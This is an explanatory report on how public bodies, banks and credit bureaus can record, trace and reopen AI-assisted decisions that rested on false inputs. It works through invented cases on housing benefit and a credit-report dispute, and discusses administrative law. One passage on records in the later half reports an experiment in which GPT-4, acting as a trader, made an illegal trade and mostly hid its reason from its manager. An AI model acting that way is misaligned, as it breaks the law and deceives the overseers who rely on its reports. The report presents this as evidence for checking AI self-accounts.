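# Reopening AI-assisted decisions when their inputs prove false

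## What it means to reopen a decision

Reopening a decision means looking at it again after everyone had treated it as finished. Governments, banks, employers, online platforms and courts make many of their decisions with data and software that others produced. Some of those decisions later turn out to rest on something false, such as an income figure that belonged to another person or a court case that never took place. Reopening them is partly a matter of administrative law, the rules on how public bodies decide and how people can challenge them. It is just as much a matter of keeping records that let anyone find out later what a decision relied on.

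In an invented case, Joan Pell works part time in a school kitchen and receives £485 a month in housing benefit. Her employer reports her pay to the tax authority, which passes the figure to the benefits office. In March a payroll clerk swaps two employees' reference numbers, and the benefits office starts receiving a full-time manager's pay figures under Pell's name. In July, software at the office compares those figures with the income limit, calculates that Pell was overpaid for four months, and puts her case in a queue marked "probable overpayment". A caseworker with ninety such cases to clear approves it. The office writes to Pell that her benefit has stopped, that she owes £1,940 and that she has one month to appeal. The letter doesn't include the income figure. She assumes that the office knows something she doesn't, and starts paying back £60 a month. The council also withdraws her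 local tax discount, which it gives to people on housing benefit. The following February the employer finds the swap and files corrected pay records. The benefits office now has Pell's true income in the same database as the debt it calculated from the false one, but nobody has asked it to do anything about the debt.

The pay record was an *input*, anything a decision relied on: a data record, a document, a legal authority, a model's score or a model's text. The "probable overpayment" flag was also an input, since the caseworker relied on it. In February the pay record became a *discredited input*, one that someone has shown, after the decision, to be fabricated, factually wrong or unable to prove what the decider used it to prove. A *decision record*, made when the decision is taken, lists the decision's inputs, rule, decider, result and route of challenge. If the office kept only a copy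 of its letter, it cannot connect the corrected pay figure with Pell's debt.

The case still falls within this report's subject even though the caseworker approved the decision. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, count a decision as automated even when software only supplies information to a human who decides. They treat automated decision-making as a process that starts when someone commissions the system and continues through the decision's effects and any later investigation.

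### Reopening, appeal and repair

An *appeal* is a challenge brought by the person affected, usually within a time limit. Pell had that right and let it lapse. *Reopening* is broader and covers any fresh look at a finished decision, whether or not the person affected asked for it. An appeal can trigger it, and so can a phone call from a payroll department. *Finality* limits both. It is the rule that a decision stands after a certain point, even if someone could still show it was wrong.

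The difference matters because an appeal leaves finding the error to the person least able to do it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank's automated system turns down because her debts look too high for her income. The cause might be a clerical error, a wrong formula or an out-of-date record, and she cannot tell from the refusal that there was any error. Huang and Grote suggest a modest remedy for such errors, which is that the bank should show applicants the record it holds, ask whether it is right, and rerun the application if it isn't.

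They also distinguish the standard of evidence for triggering a review from the higher standard for overturning the decision. In Pell's case, the employer's corrected return plainly meets the lower standard. Whether it meets the higher one depends on a recalculation, since she might have been over the limit for some other reason.

Repairing the system for the future is also different from reopening a decision. If the benefits office added a check for sudden jumps in reported pay, next year's claimants would be better off, but Pell would still be paying £60 a month towards the £1,940. Huang and Grote similarly distinguish recourse, which helps a person get a better decision next time, from contesting, which aims to change a past one. They treat whether the model should be used at all as a separate question. A model can have a good overall record and still be wrong about one applicant. *The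 Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites a growing literature on redress which holds that governance must deal with harm after it happens as well as prevent it, and calls for durable records and chances to revisit AI-assisted decisions.

### Four kinds of fault

How many people a reopening has to reach depends mostly on what went wrong.

Sometimes the source data were wrong, as they were for Pell. Such an error usually affects one person at first, or two if their records were swapped. After the swap, the manager's file shows a kitchen assistant's wages, and if the manager claims any benefit, the error will favour the manager and no one will appeal it. The number of people affected grows when other bodies reuse the record or when the mistake is in a calculation. A wrong formula for the debt-to-income ratio, unlike a typing error in Aisha's file, affects every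 applicant whose ratio the bank computed with it.

A decision can also rest on an accurate record that doesn't support it. HMRC, the UK tax authority, suspended Child Benefit payments because of travel records. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that these records capture an intention to travel and cannot establish on their own where a person lives. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which inferred fortnightly earnings from annual income, had the same flaw. *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, and the Future of Criminal Justice* (2026) distinguishes a conviction, which records an event, from the conclusion that the person is still dangerous, which is a judgment somebody drew from it. Faults of this kind nearly always affect many decisions, because someone has written the bad inference into a rule and applied it to everybody. Correcting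 the data can't fix these decisions, because the data are already correct. Some of the outcomes are also right (some of the travellers really had moved abroad), so the decision-maker needs other evidence to tell the cases apart.

An input may also be false because a language model invented it. Suppose the caseworker had asked a model to summarise Pell's file, and the summary mentioned a phone call in which she admitted to working extra hours, when no such call took place. No faulty source record exists to be corrected. Courts have seen the same problem in lawyers' filings that cite nonexistent cases. An invented fact or authority normally damages only one decision, because the model writes new text for each file. But later decision-makers may copy the text and treat it as part of the record. An office that finds one invented phone call among ten thousand summaries also has good reason to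 check a sample of the rest.

The last possibility is a defect in the model or its training data. If a fraud model learned from old cases that investigators had labelled wrongly, every decision that used its scores is open to doubt, though many would have come out the same with a better model. No one can detect the problem from a single file, because a score of 0.7 looks the same whether the labels behind it were right or wrong. *The Imperishable Record* warns that an old risk score may stay in a profile and feed later models, and argues that it should not support a new score until someone has re-examined its basis. Cobbe and colleagues point out, however, that problems often begin outside the model, in the purpose people put it to or the assumptions they made when designing the process around it.

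### Why automation changes the problem

A clerk's misreading of a paper file could spoil a few decisions if colleagues trusted the file, but linked computer systems spread the same mistake much further. *Automated Administrative Chain Decisions & Legal Protection* (Van Eck, 2019) studies Dutch agencies that base their decisions on one another's. The Social Insurance Bank decides who gets child benefit, and it processes 77% of applications without human involvement. A different agency then treats that decision as the first condition for a further payment called child budget. The child budget decision is a *dependent decision*, meaning one that used a given input, either directly or through another decision or a model. The decision that took away Pell's tax discount is also a dependent decision.

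Radboud Recharge's *How rigid algorithms will soon trouble the government* reports that a change to a Dutch resident's personal record reaches every affiliated agency within 24 hours, which makes a mistake harder to undo. In *The Digital Cage*, Widlak gives the example of a model citizen who travels abroad too often for work and loses almost everything, from her parking permit to her right to vote. Corrections spread less easily than errors. Dutch law treats a decision that a court quashes as never having existed, but van Eck found that the next agency in the chain has trouble acting on that, and that some agencies avoid revising old decisions because they fear the effect on their IT systems.

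Decision-makers who have never exchanged records can still make the same error if they use the same model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) compares two sets of job applications. In an earlier study of 83,000 applications sent to 108 large American firms, the share of applicants rejected by every firm was very close to what independent decisions would produce. This was not the case among employers using screening models from the vendor pymetrics, where rejection at one company necessarily meant rejection at any other company with the same model. An applicant needed to submit 25 applications instead of 10 to bring the chance of being rejected by every employer below 0.1%.

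Even different models make related mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates firms that each shortlist a quarter of applicants. If *n* firms choose independently, the share of applicants rejected by all of them should be (1 − 0.25)ⁿ, or about 0.3% for 20 firms. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the share stayed at around 20%. That measure ignores whether applicants suited the job, so some of the 20% may have been rejected for good reason. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a single shared algorithm raises the risk of being rejected everywhere. Even if sharing a model doesn't make outcomes worse overall, forty employers that use the same faulty model all have decisions to re-examine, and when one of them finds the fault, the other thirty-nine may not hear about it.

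The people affected are poorly placed to report the error. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) quotes the point that nobody can correct a wrong decision without seeing the data or inferences behind it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that people need, among other things, the actual input values the system used about them. European data protection law gives people a right to contest a decision, but only if the decision rests solely on automated processing, so a caseworker's click of approval might well have denied Pell that right.

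Officials often know little more than the people affected. Van Eck could not obtain the Dutch systems' decision rules in a form that anyone could assess, so a judge reviewing such a decision cannot fully check it either. When she asked who was responsible, people kept sending her to someone else. Widlak complains that the government doesn't know who uses its data or what an error in a register will lead to. A body that waits for appeals therefore relies on people who mostly cannot know that they have grounds to appeal.

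### Power spent, matter judged, time expired

Even if the benefits office discovers its mistake and wants to correct it, it may lack the legal power to do so. A decision-maker who is *functus officio* (Latin for "having performed the office") has used up the power to decide.

In *Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Bhardwaj* (2002), the High Court of Australia upheld a tribunal's power to reopen a decision it had made without seeing a fax from the applicant's agent. An official had cancelled Rajiv Bhardwaj's student visa, and he was due to appear before the tribunal on 15 September 1998. The evening before, his agent faxed to say that he was ill and to ask for another date. The tribunal member never saw the fax, assumed that Bhardwaj had nothing to say, and upheld the cancellation. When the agent pointed out the missed fax, the tribunal held the hearing and reversed the cancellation.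 The immigration minister argued that the tribunal had used up its power to decide the case in September, and lost in three courts. Chief Justice Gleeson agreed that people need to know where they stand and that "finality is a powerful consideration", but held that in September the tribunal had not yet carried out the review that the statute required.

Under the general rule in *Chandler v Alberta Association of Architects*, a 1989 Supreme Court of Canada case, a tribunal cannot reopen a final decision just because it has changed its mind, made an error within its powers or seen circumstances change. It can do so if a statute allows it, or to correct a slip or wording that fails to express what it plainly meant. The headnote, reprinted in *Book of Materials* (Finkelstein and Vegh, 2010), records a split of three judges to two. The majority wanted a looser rule for tribunals than for courts,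 and let a professional board resume a case after a court had quashed penalties that the board had no power to impose. The dissenters thought that the parties would then never be sure a matter was over. Pell's wrong pay figure looks like an ordinary error within the office's powers, so the office would probably need a statute that lets it reopen the decision.

*Public Law Essentials* (Sibley, 2024) describes an Australian tax case, *Pintarich*, in which an official entered details into a template program and the resulting letter, apparently by accident, cancelled an interest charge. Two judges held that the letter was not a decision, because a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it, and the official had never considered the interest. The tax office was therefore free to send a much larger bill two years later. On that reasoning,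 a letter that software produces with no human thought behind it may never have been final, which could help someone like Pell or, as in *Pintarich*, cost the person money.

*Res judicata*, "a matter judged", means that once a court has finally decided a claim, the parties cannot bring the same claim again. *Doctrine of Functus Officio*, an article in the Canadian Bar Review, calls it the doctrinal cousin of functus officio. A *limitation period* is a deadline for bringing a claim or challenge. When Bhardwaj's case arose, anyone who wanted the Federal Court to review a migration tribunal's decision had 28 days from notification to apply, and the statute forbade the court to accept a later application. Dutch taxpayers have six weeks to object to an income tax assessment, though van Eck notes that Dutch tax law gives them some ways to contest it later. A period that starts with notice of the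 decision can easily end before anyone learns that an input was false, as happened to Pell, whose month ran out in August, before the payroll error surfaced in February.

### The order of the work

For a body in the position of Pell's benefits office, the tasks come in roughly this order:

1. Make a decision record at the time, with the inputs in it.
2. Learn that an input was wrong, and pass the correction to everyone who received it.
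3. Find the dependent decisions, including those that other bodies made.
4. Stop the harm, such as debt collection, while someone checks the cases.
5. Establish who has the power to reopen them, and whether time has run out.
6. Test whether each outcome could have been different without the discredited input.
7. Where it could, decide again, and keep the bad input from influencing the new decision.
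8. Choose between examining cases one by one, cancelling a whole group at once and asking the legislature to act.
9. Leave closed the decisions that ought to stay closed, and give the reasons.

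## What to record when the decision is made

When the benefits office makes a decision, it has to save the information a reopening would need, because much of it exists only briefly. In July the office's database showed Joan Pell's June pay as £2,940. In February her employer's correction replaced that figure with £870. Unless somebody saved the original figure, a reviewer who opens the file in March will see a kitchen assistant on £870 a month who owes £1,940 for earning too much, and will find nothing that explains why.

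Cobbe and colleagues call a decision process *reviewable* if its records let other people assess it afterwards. They took the idea from English administrative law, where a court mostly examines how an official reached a decision rather than whether the outcome was right. Their framework has twelve steps, and at each one the organisation considers what a later reviewer would need. Using the system in a particular case is the step that matters most for reopening. Records of that step must capture "what actually occurs", because daily practice drifts from the manual. Pell's office may have a procedure for checking surprising pay figures with the claimant, but a reviewer needs to know whether this caseworker followed it.

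They want organisations to record only information that is accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to whoever will review it. A fact can be as hard to find in an enormous log as it would be with no log at all. They leave the format of the record open.

### A record for Joan Pell

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model programs that trade securities, proposes testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. The record below is meant to pass that test. It assumes that the caseworker also asked a language model to summarise Pell's file. The new details, like the rest of the case, are invented.

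| Field | Entry | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Record | HB-20417, 14 July, 10:42, before the letter went out | Case system |
| Question | Was Pell entitled to housing benefit from March to June? | Matching software |
| Why it needed a decision | Reported pay is far above the pay on her claim form | Matching software |
| Pay figures | £2,940 a month, March to June (copies). Source: tax authority, from the employer's returns under payroll reference 5521. Arrival date of each figure | Data feed |
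| Claim form | £870 a month, dated the previous October. Fingerprint and location of the original | Document store |
| Flag | "Probable overpayment", 9 July, matching software version 3.2 | Matching software |
| Model's summary | Full text; model name and version, prompt version and settings; fingerprints of the three documents retrieved | Software that calls the model |
| Rule | Income rule in force from March to June: no benefit in a month when pay exceeds £1,600. 4 × £485 = £1,940 | Case system |
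| Human part | Caseworker 22, who may approve debts up to £5,000. Opened the flag and the summary but not the claim form. Approved without changes | Access log |
| Result | End of benefit from 14 July; debt of £1,940. Notices to Pell and to the council's tax office | Case system |
| Not established | That Pell misreported her pay, or that anyone checked the figures with her employer | Caseworker |
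| Depends on | The pay figures belonging to Pell, and the employer not correcting them | Case system |
| Repeatable | The calculation, but not the model's summary or the caseworker's judgment | Case system |
| Challenge | Appeal to the tribunal by 14 August. Reports of a wrong pay figure to the data team at any time | Case system |

The office can keep an input as a copy or as a fingerprint. A copy preserves the information the caseworker had. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. It takes almost no space and shows whether a document that turns up later is the same one, but it can't show what a claim form said if the document store deletes the form after a year. A fingerprint also does little to hide a pay figure, since anyone can compute the fingerprints of every plausible salary and look for a match. It makes sense to copy short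 values and to fingerprint long documents whose originals will survive.

The office has to keep the text of any summary the model wrote, because a reviewer can't count on recovering it by asking again. Vendors update the models they host, sometimes without notice, and even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that reran financial agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. Leading models were 50% to 96% repeatable, while small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate. The model's version and settings are also worth recording, because they help to show whether a different answer came from chance or from a new model.

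A reviewer can use the list of retrieved documents to spot an invented fact. If the summary mentions a phone call and none of the three documents does, the reviewer can see within minutes that the model probably made it up. Without the list, the reviewer has to search the whole file and may still wonder whether the call is recorded somewhere else.

The record should identify the rule by the exact policy clauses behind the decision, since naming the regulations isn't enough. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires each record to include these clauses, along with identifiers that link it to the records before and after it in the chain.

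The caseworker's click is weak evidence of human judgment. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false. Zhao and colleagues add that even a full set of records could not show what the person who clicked had understood. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* criticises companies for offering an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, and says the evidence should include a named reviewer, that person's powers and what triggers an intervention. In Pell's record, the approval is less informative than the fact that caseworker 22 never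 opened the claim form.

The "depends on" entry shows the office what to watch for. A corrected return for any month from March to June is a reason to look at HB-20417 again, whether or not Pell complains. Missing markers on Robodebt files made it harder for Australia to work out which debts to withdraw.

### Connecting one record to the next

Pell's record covers one decision, but the wrong pay figure started with an employer and ended in a council tax bill. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose recording the data flows that lead to a decision, and its effects, across all the systems and organisations involved. Programmers can build the recording into each application, which gives focused records but catches only what they thought to include. The operating system or platform can instead log every movement of data, which misses less but produces huge logs that are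 hard to interpret. Software can't observe what a member of staff was thinking, so someone has to type that in. Most organisations will probably need a mixture of methods.

Organisations can join their records up only if they describe them in the same way. A widely used vocabulary is PROV, which W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines (W3C sets technical standards for the web). In PROV, an *entity* is a thing with some fixed features, such as a file. An *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for what happens, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Part of Pell's case looks like this in simplified notation:

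```
used(calculation, June-pay-v1)
used(calculation, income-limit)
wasGeneratedBy(debt, calculation)
wasDerivedFrom(debt, June-pay-v1)
wasAssociatedWith(approval, caseworker-22)
actedOnBehalfOf(caseworker-22, benefits-office)
```

The "v1" is there because an entity's features are fixed. In W3C's example, a car in Boston and the same car once driven to Cambridge can be two entities. The June pay figure that arrived in July and the corrected figure that arrived in February are also two entities, the second a revision of the first. The debt stays linked to the July figure, which was wrong.

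Using something is also different from deriving a result from it. The caseworker used the model's summary, but the £1,940 came from the pay figures, so a false sentence in the summary might not have changed that amount. PROV has no test for when a derivation exists, so whoever designs the record has to decide what counts as one. The separate step of computing which decisions depend on an input requires the recorded derivations.

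*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents. It adds an entry for each call to a model, with the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The paper demonstrates this on a metal 3D-printing project in which GPT-4o helps to choose the control settings for each layer. Each choice informs the next, so one bad answer can spoil the layers above it, and the recorded links let engineers trace a fault back to the prompt and data behind it. The evaluation is preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls PROV the most mature standard vocabulary for this purpose, but treats the conflict between detail and speed as unsolved. One option it mentions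 is to keep full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. Under that option, a decision that stops someone's rent money should surely get full provenance.

### Well-formed, adequate and true

An office could fill in every row of Pell's table and still produce a useless record. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, starts from a reader who wasn't there and has only the record and the items it cites. That reader should be able to explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, work it out again and challenge it. Those uses lead to ten questions:

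1. What did someone assert, and who asserted it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. What material did the decider consider?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule did the decider apply, and how?
6. What status resulted, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does the status not establish?
8. What must stay true for the status to hold?
9. Can someone derive the decision again, and which parts can nobody repeat?
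10. On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it?

Each question is included because a record without an answer to it would be inadequate for at least one of the uses. Pell's letter covered little beyond the result and the time limit for an appeal.

A record is well formed if software can confirm that it has the right structure, no blank answers and no contradictions between its parts. It is adequate if the answers are specific enough to use, which only a reader can judge. It is true if it matches what happened, which can't be checked from the record alone. (Brandes calls these conformance, adequacy and fidelity.) A record can be good even if the decision was wrong, and a good record allows a reviewer to find the mistake.

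To show how little software can confirm, Brandes tested 164 variants of three invented records, each variant containing one defect. The records used a format from earlier work and covered a disputed dataset label, an image release and a change to a clinical-trial registry. The format's built-in validation rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required property. It accepted the other 113, which had blank answers, gaps in subject-specific fields, or contradictions such as a rule citing evidence that the record didn't list. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. Three additional checks caught the remaining defects, but the same person had designed the checks and the defects to match, so the counts don't show how often validation fails on real records.

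Two more invented records passed every check. One listed a split vote on the dataset label as unanimous, and a reader could discover this only from the annotation platform's own log. The other applied a rule for changes made after a trial starts to a change made before the start. A reader could find that error by comparing the rule with the dates of the change and the trial's start, which the record listed correctly.

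The study then examined a format designed by others. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a post or an account, and the platforms also submit statements of reasons to a public database. The database format has 35 attributes, with room for full answers to four of the ten questions: the material considered, the decider, the rule and the result. It has room for partial answers on what someone asserted and what the result does not establish. It has no place to record why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could derive it again or how to challenge it. The Act does require platforms to tell the affected user how to seek redress, so the information about challenges is missing from the public copy, not from what the user receives.

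In practice, platforms recorded less than the format allows. Of 25 statements, each from a different platform, only two had free text that touched on any of the four uncovered questions. Eighteen statements (24 on a stricter reading) had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, although the format has a field for this. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. Another stated that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the upload would work.

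The sample of 25 is tiny compared with the 4.7 billion statements in the database, and 23 of them came from a single day. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades, with no independent human coder. The study did not test whether readers do better with such a record than with an ordinary one, and it does not claim that the record would satisfy any law. Still, a single "VIDE" entry shows that making a field compulsory doesn't ensure that it is filled in properly.

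### False and missing records

Staff sometimes have reasons to fill in records badly. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes were positive. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people altering information in bulk to meet performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. The respondents came from an online panel and most had five years' experience or less, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Nearly half (47%) said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, which may help explain the evasion. If Pell's office ranked caseworkers by how many documents they opened, caseworkers would soon start opening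 documents without reading them.

The best protection against missing entries is a second record that the decider doesn't write. Zhao and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that an organisation can't use its own log to show that the log is complete. In Pell's case, the tax authority's list of the figures it sent would serve as the second record.

A language model's account of its own reasoning deserves similar suspicion. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and learned something it could not legally trade on. In most runs it placed the trade anyway, and it seldom told its manager why. In another test, models' explanations of which inputs mattered did not match what had driven their answers. The survey includes a worked record of a fictional share purchase based on an altered headline, in which the stated reason is the only field that relies on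 the trading agent's own account. A reviewer can use the other fields, including the headline's source and the broker's confirmation, to discover that the original news feed never carried the headline. If Pell's office stores a model's reasoning at all, it should label that reasoning as a claim to check.

Records can also disappear. A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each record includes the fingerprint of the one before it, so that changing an old record breaks the later links. But Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, points out that a chain that has lost its newest entries still passes inspection, because the remaining links still match. The system in that study, which decides whether AI agents may take particular actions, saves each decision before returning it and withholds the decision if the save fails. Shaw subjected it to crashes, network failures and full disks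 over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, and every decision it returned had a record. When the database was set to confirm each save before the data reached the disk, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that users had already received, and every chain still passed inspection. With the safer setting, which waits for the disk, 287 requests got a record but no answer, so an entry in the log doesn't prove that anyone acted on the decision.

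Saving first took about 45% of the server's time per decision. On one laptop, a single customer organisation could make about 58 decisions a second. That is more than 200,000 an hour, which would be ample for a benefits office but perhaps not for a large online platform.

### Privacy and how long to keep the record

The contents of the records are likely to be a harder problem for Pell's office than the speed of writing them. HB-20417 shows her pay, her debt and her employer. It also contains the manager's salary under her name, so if she asks for her file, the office may give her someone else's personal data. But deleting that salary figure would destroy the evidence of why she has a debt. A sensible compromise is to mark the figure as wrong, block its use in new decisions and restrict who can see it. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records may interest law enforcement agencies, and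 advise keeping a log of who looks at them. Singh, Cobbe and Norval note that provenance can also help with deletion duties, because it shows where copies of a person's data have gone.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives the minimum as six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have the same six-month minimum under Article 26(6), according to IAPP.

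These duties have been postponed and will start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding on public benefits or credit, and on 2 August 2028 for the products that Annex I covers. Zhao and colleagues give these dates and add that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Even if a system logged every event, it could still be impossible to trace a debt to the pay figure it was based on.

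Six months would also have been too short for Pell, because the office could have deleted its July logs in January and her employer didn't file the correction until February. At £60 a month she would need 33 months to pay off the £1,940, so the office has good reason to keep the record at least until she finishes.

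## Learning that an input was wrong and passing the correction on

Even a perfect record of Joan Pell's case would have gone unread in February, because her employer's correction reached the benefits office as a routine update and nobody had set up the software to flag a changed figure for a past month. The office can fix that by deciding beforehand which events suggest that an input is false and how staff should respond to each.

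### Signals and trigger levels

A correction from the source is the best evidence an office is likely to get. An employer knows what it paid, so its corrected return almost certainly gives the right pay figure, though it doesn't establish whether Pell owes anything. Software can detect corrections by comparing each incoming record with the one it replaces.

A failed citation check is nearly as strong a sign of a wrong input. If a ruling relies on a court case that a clerk can't find in the law reports or the court's own register, a person or an AI model probably invented it. The office can check facts the same way, for example by looking in its telephone log for a call mentioned in the model's summary.

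A single complaint is weaker evidence, and the value of several depends on how the office groups them. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) describes how software at the American credit bureaus rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, even though some people now draft their complaints with ChatGPT. Ten people using the same chatbot could send the same sentence about ten genuine and unrelated errors. The office learns more by grouping complaints by the input they concern, such as one employer's returns for March.

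The office needs to compare its losses on appeal with its usual rate. Suppose it normally loses 10% of its appeals but has lost 8 of the last 20 about debts calculated from payroll data. Chance alone would produce a result at least that bad about once in 2,400 times. A lack of losses would be much weaker evidence that the data is accurate, because most people in Pell's position never appeal.

An audit can find errors that nobody has complained about, including those that favour the person, like the manager's. But a clean sample can still leave many errors undetected. If staff check 300 of 10,000 model-written summaries and find no invented facts, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 100 bad summaries, because a sample of that size would miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

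The office can respond to a signal with a warning, which marks the input as doubtful so that the next caseworker checks it before using it. It can also search for every decision that used the input. One possible set of triggers is:

| Signal | Warn when | Search when |
|---|---|---|
| Correction by the source | No separate warning needed | The correction arrives |
| Failed citation check | One database has no entry | The court has no record either |
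| Complaints | One person gives a specific reason | Three unconnected people report the same input, or one sends a document that contradicts it |
| Losses on appeal | The loss rate for one rule doubles | A tribunal gives a reason that would apply to other files |
| Audit sample | The error seems confined to one file | The error came from a shared source, rule or model |

The numbers are judgement calls, and an office should adjust them to its own error rates. The standard of proof for a search can be even lower than Huang and Grote's standard for triggering a review, because a search only produces a list and changes nothing for anyone on it. A reasonable suspicion about an identifiable input should be enough. An office should tell other organisations that the input is false only if it probably is, since they may act on the news. If the records are poor, a search means reading files by hand,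 and managers will be tempted to raise the standard until nothing meets it.

Any member of staff should be able to add a warning, and software should start a search automatically when a source issues a correction. For other signals, a data team should decide whether to search, and should record its reasons when it refuses. The team shouldn't report to the managers whose decisions are in doubt, because those managers have an interest in not searching. In Australia, for example, officials ignored tribunal rulings against Robodebt.

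The supplier of the data shouldn't have the last word either. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025) required Equifax, one of the three largest American credit bureaus, to track how often each supplier sent illogical replies to disputes, how often people had to dispute its data again, and how often it confirmed disputed data as accurate. A supplier that confirms everything may not be checking. Equifax had to use these measures to identify suppliers that might not be investigating properly, and those whose failings were so persistent that it should remove their data from people's files.

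### A disputed debt, step by step

In another invented case, Daniel Ortiz of Ohio applies for a car loan. The lender buys a report on him from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and sells them to lenders, employers and landlords. The report lists an unpaid $3,100 debt to a furniture shop, but a different Daniel Ortiz owes that money. The lender refuses the loan.

Section 611 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives Ortiz a way to correct the file. Congress last amended it in 2018, and under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* the main steps are:

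1. Ortiz tells the bureau that the debt isn't his. The bureau must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days of receiving the dispute.
2. Within five business days, the bureau notifies the shop and passes on all the relevant information he sent.
3. The shop replies. If Ortiz sends more relevant information during the 30 days, the bureau can take up to 15 days longer, unless it has already found the item wrong or impossible to verify.
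4. If the item is inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify, the bureau deletes or corrects it and tells the shop.
5. Within five business days of finishing, the bureau sends Ortiz the result and a revised report.
6. If Ortiz asks, the bureau notifies earlier recipients whom he names that it has deleted the item. He can name anyone who received it in a report for employment purposes in the past two years, or for any other purpose in the past six months.

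The bureau can stop early if it reasonably judges the dispute frivolous, but it has to give him its reasons. If it keeps the debt on file, he can add a short statement, and later reports must normally mark the debt as disputed, which is a warning in the sense used above.

Under the standard in step 4, Ortiz doesn't have to prove that the debt belongs to someone else, because the bureau must delete a debt that nobody can verify. This rule also gives people a reason to dispute accurate records in the hope that the supplier won't confirm them. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* reports that the CFPB has complained of businesses that do this to raise their clients' scores.

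The chain stops after step 6. Ortiz has to know about this right, ask the bureau to send the notice and name the lender. The lender then learns that the debt is gone from his file, but nothing in section 611 requires it to look at his application again. He can make a new application, perhaps at a higher interest rate, but the old refusal stands. If he discovers the mistake eight months after the lender received the report, he can't even require the bureau to send the notice.

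### How disputes work in practice

Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month, according to the CFPB. It accepted the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings. In a typical dispute over a debt, Equifax sent the supplier one or two numeric codes, sometimes with a few words of explanation, and attached any documents from the consumer. The supplier replied with a two-digit code indicating whether the record was right, along with any changes to the account. In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax followed this reply without review, even if it held documents that contradicted the reply. In Ortiz's case, the furniture shop would in effect decide whether its own record was wrong.

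Deleted debts could also come back. Equifax usually suppressed a deleted item, which left a trace in its system that could block the same item later. Sometimes it erased the item completely, so it had nothing to compare with a new submission. Even a suppressed debt could return if the creditor sold it to a debt collector that reported it under its own name. The law allows a bureau to restore a deleted item only if the supplier certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the bureau must then tell the consumer within five business days. Equifax couldn't follow that rule for items it didn't recognise as previously deleted. If a benefits office erased Pell's wrong pay figure completely, an old payroll file could likewise restore it without anyone noticing.

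The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024, and 5.8 million of them concerned credit or other consumer reports, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Companies answered 40% of the credit and consumer reporting complaints with non-monetary relief, such as a corrected report. These figures don't measure how often credit files are wrong, because a person can complain about four companies in one session, some complaints are false, and people who never check their files don't complain.

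The bureaus' own records of past disputes look unreliable. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of complainants said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. From January 2024 to mid-2025, Experian's answers roughly matched this, but Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 37% of complaints and TransUnion in about 30%. The three bureaus' customers are unlikely to differ that much, so a more likely cause is how the bureaus keep and search their records. The consent order had already criticised Equifax for scattering dispute records across several systems.

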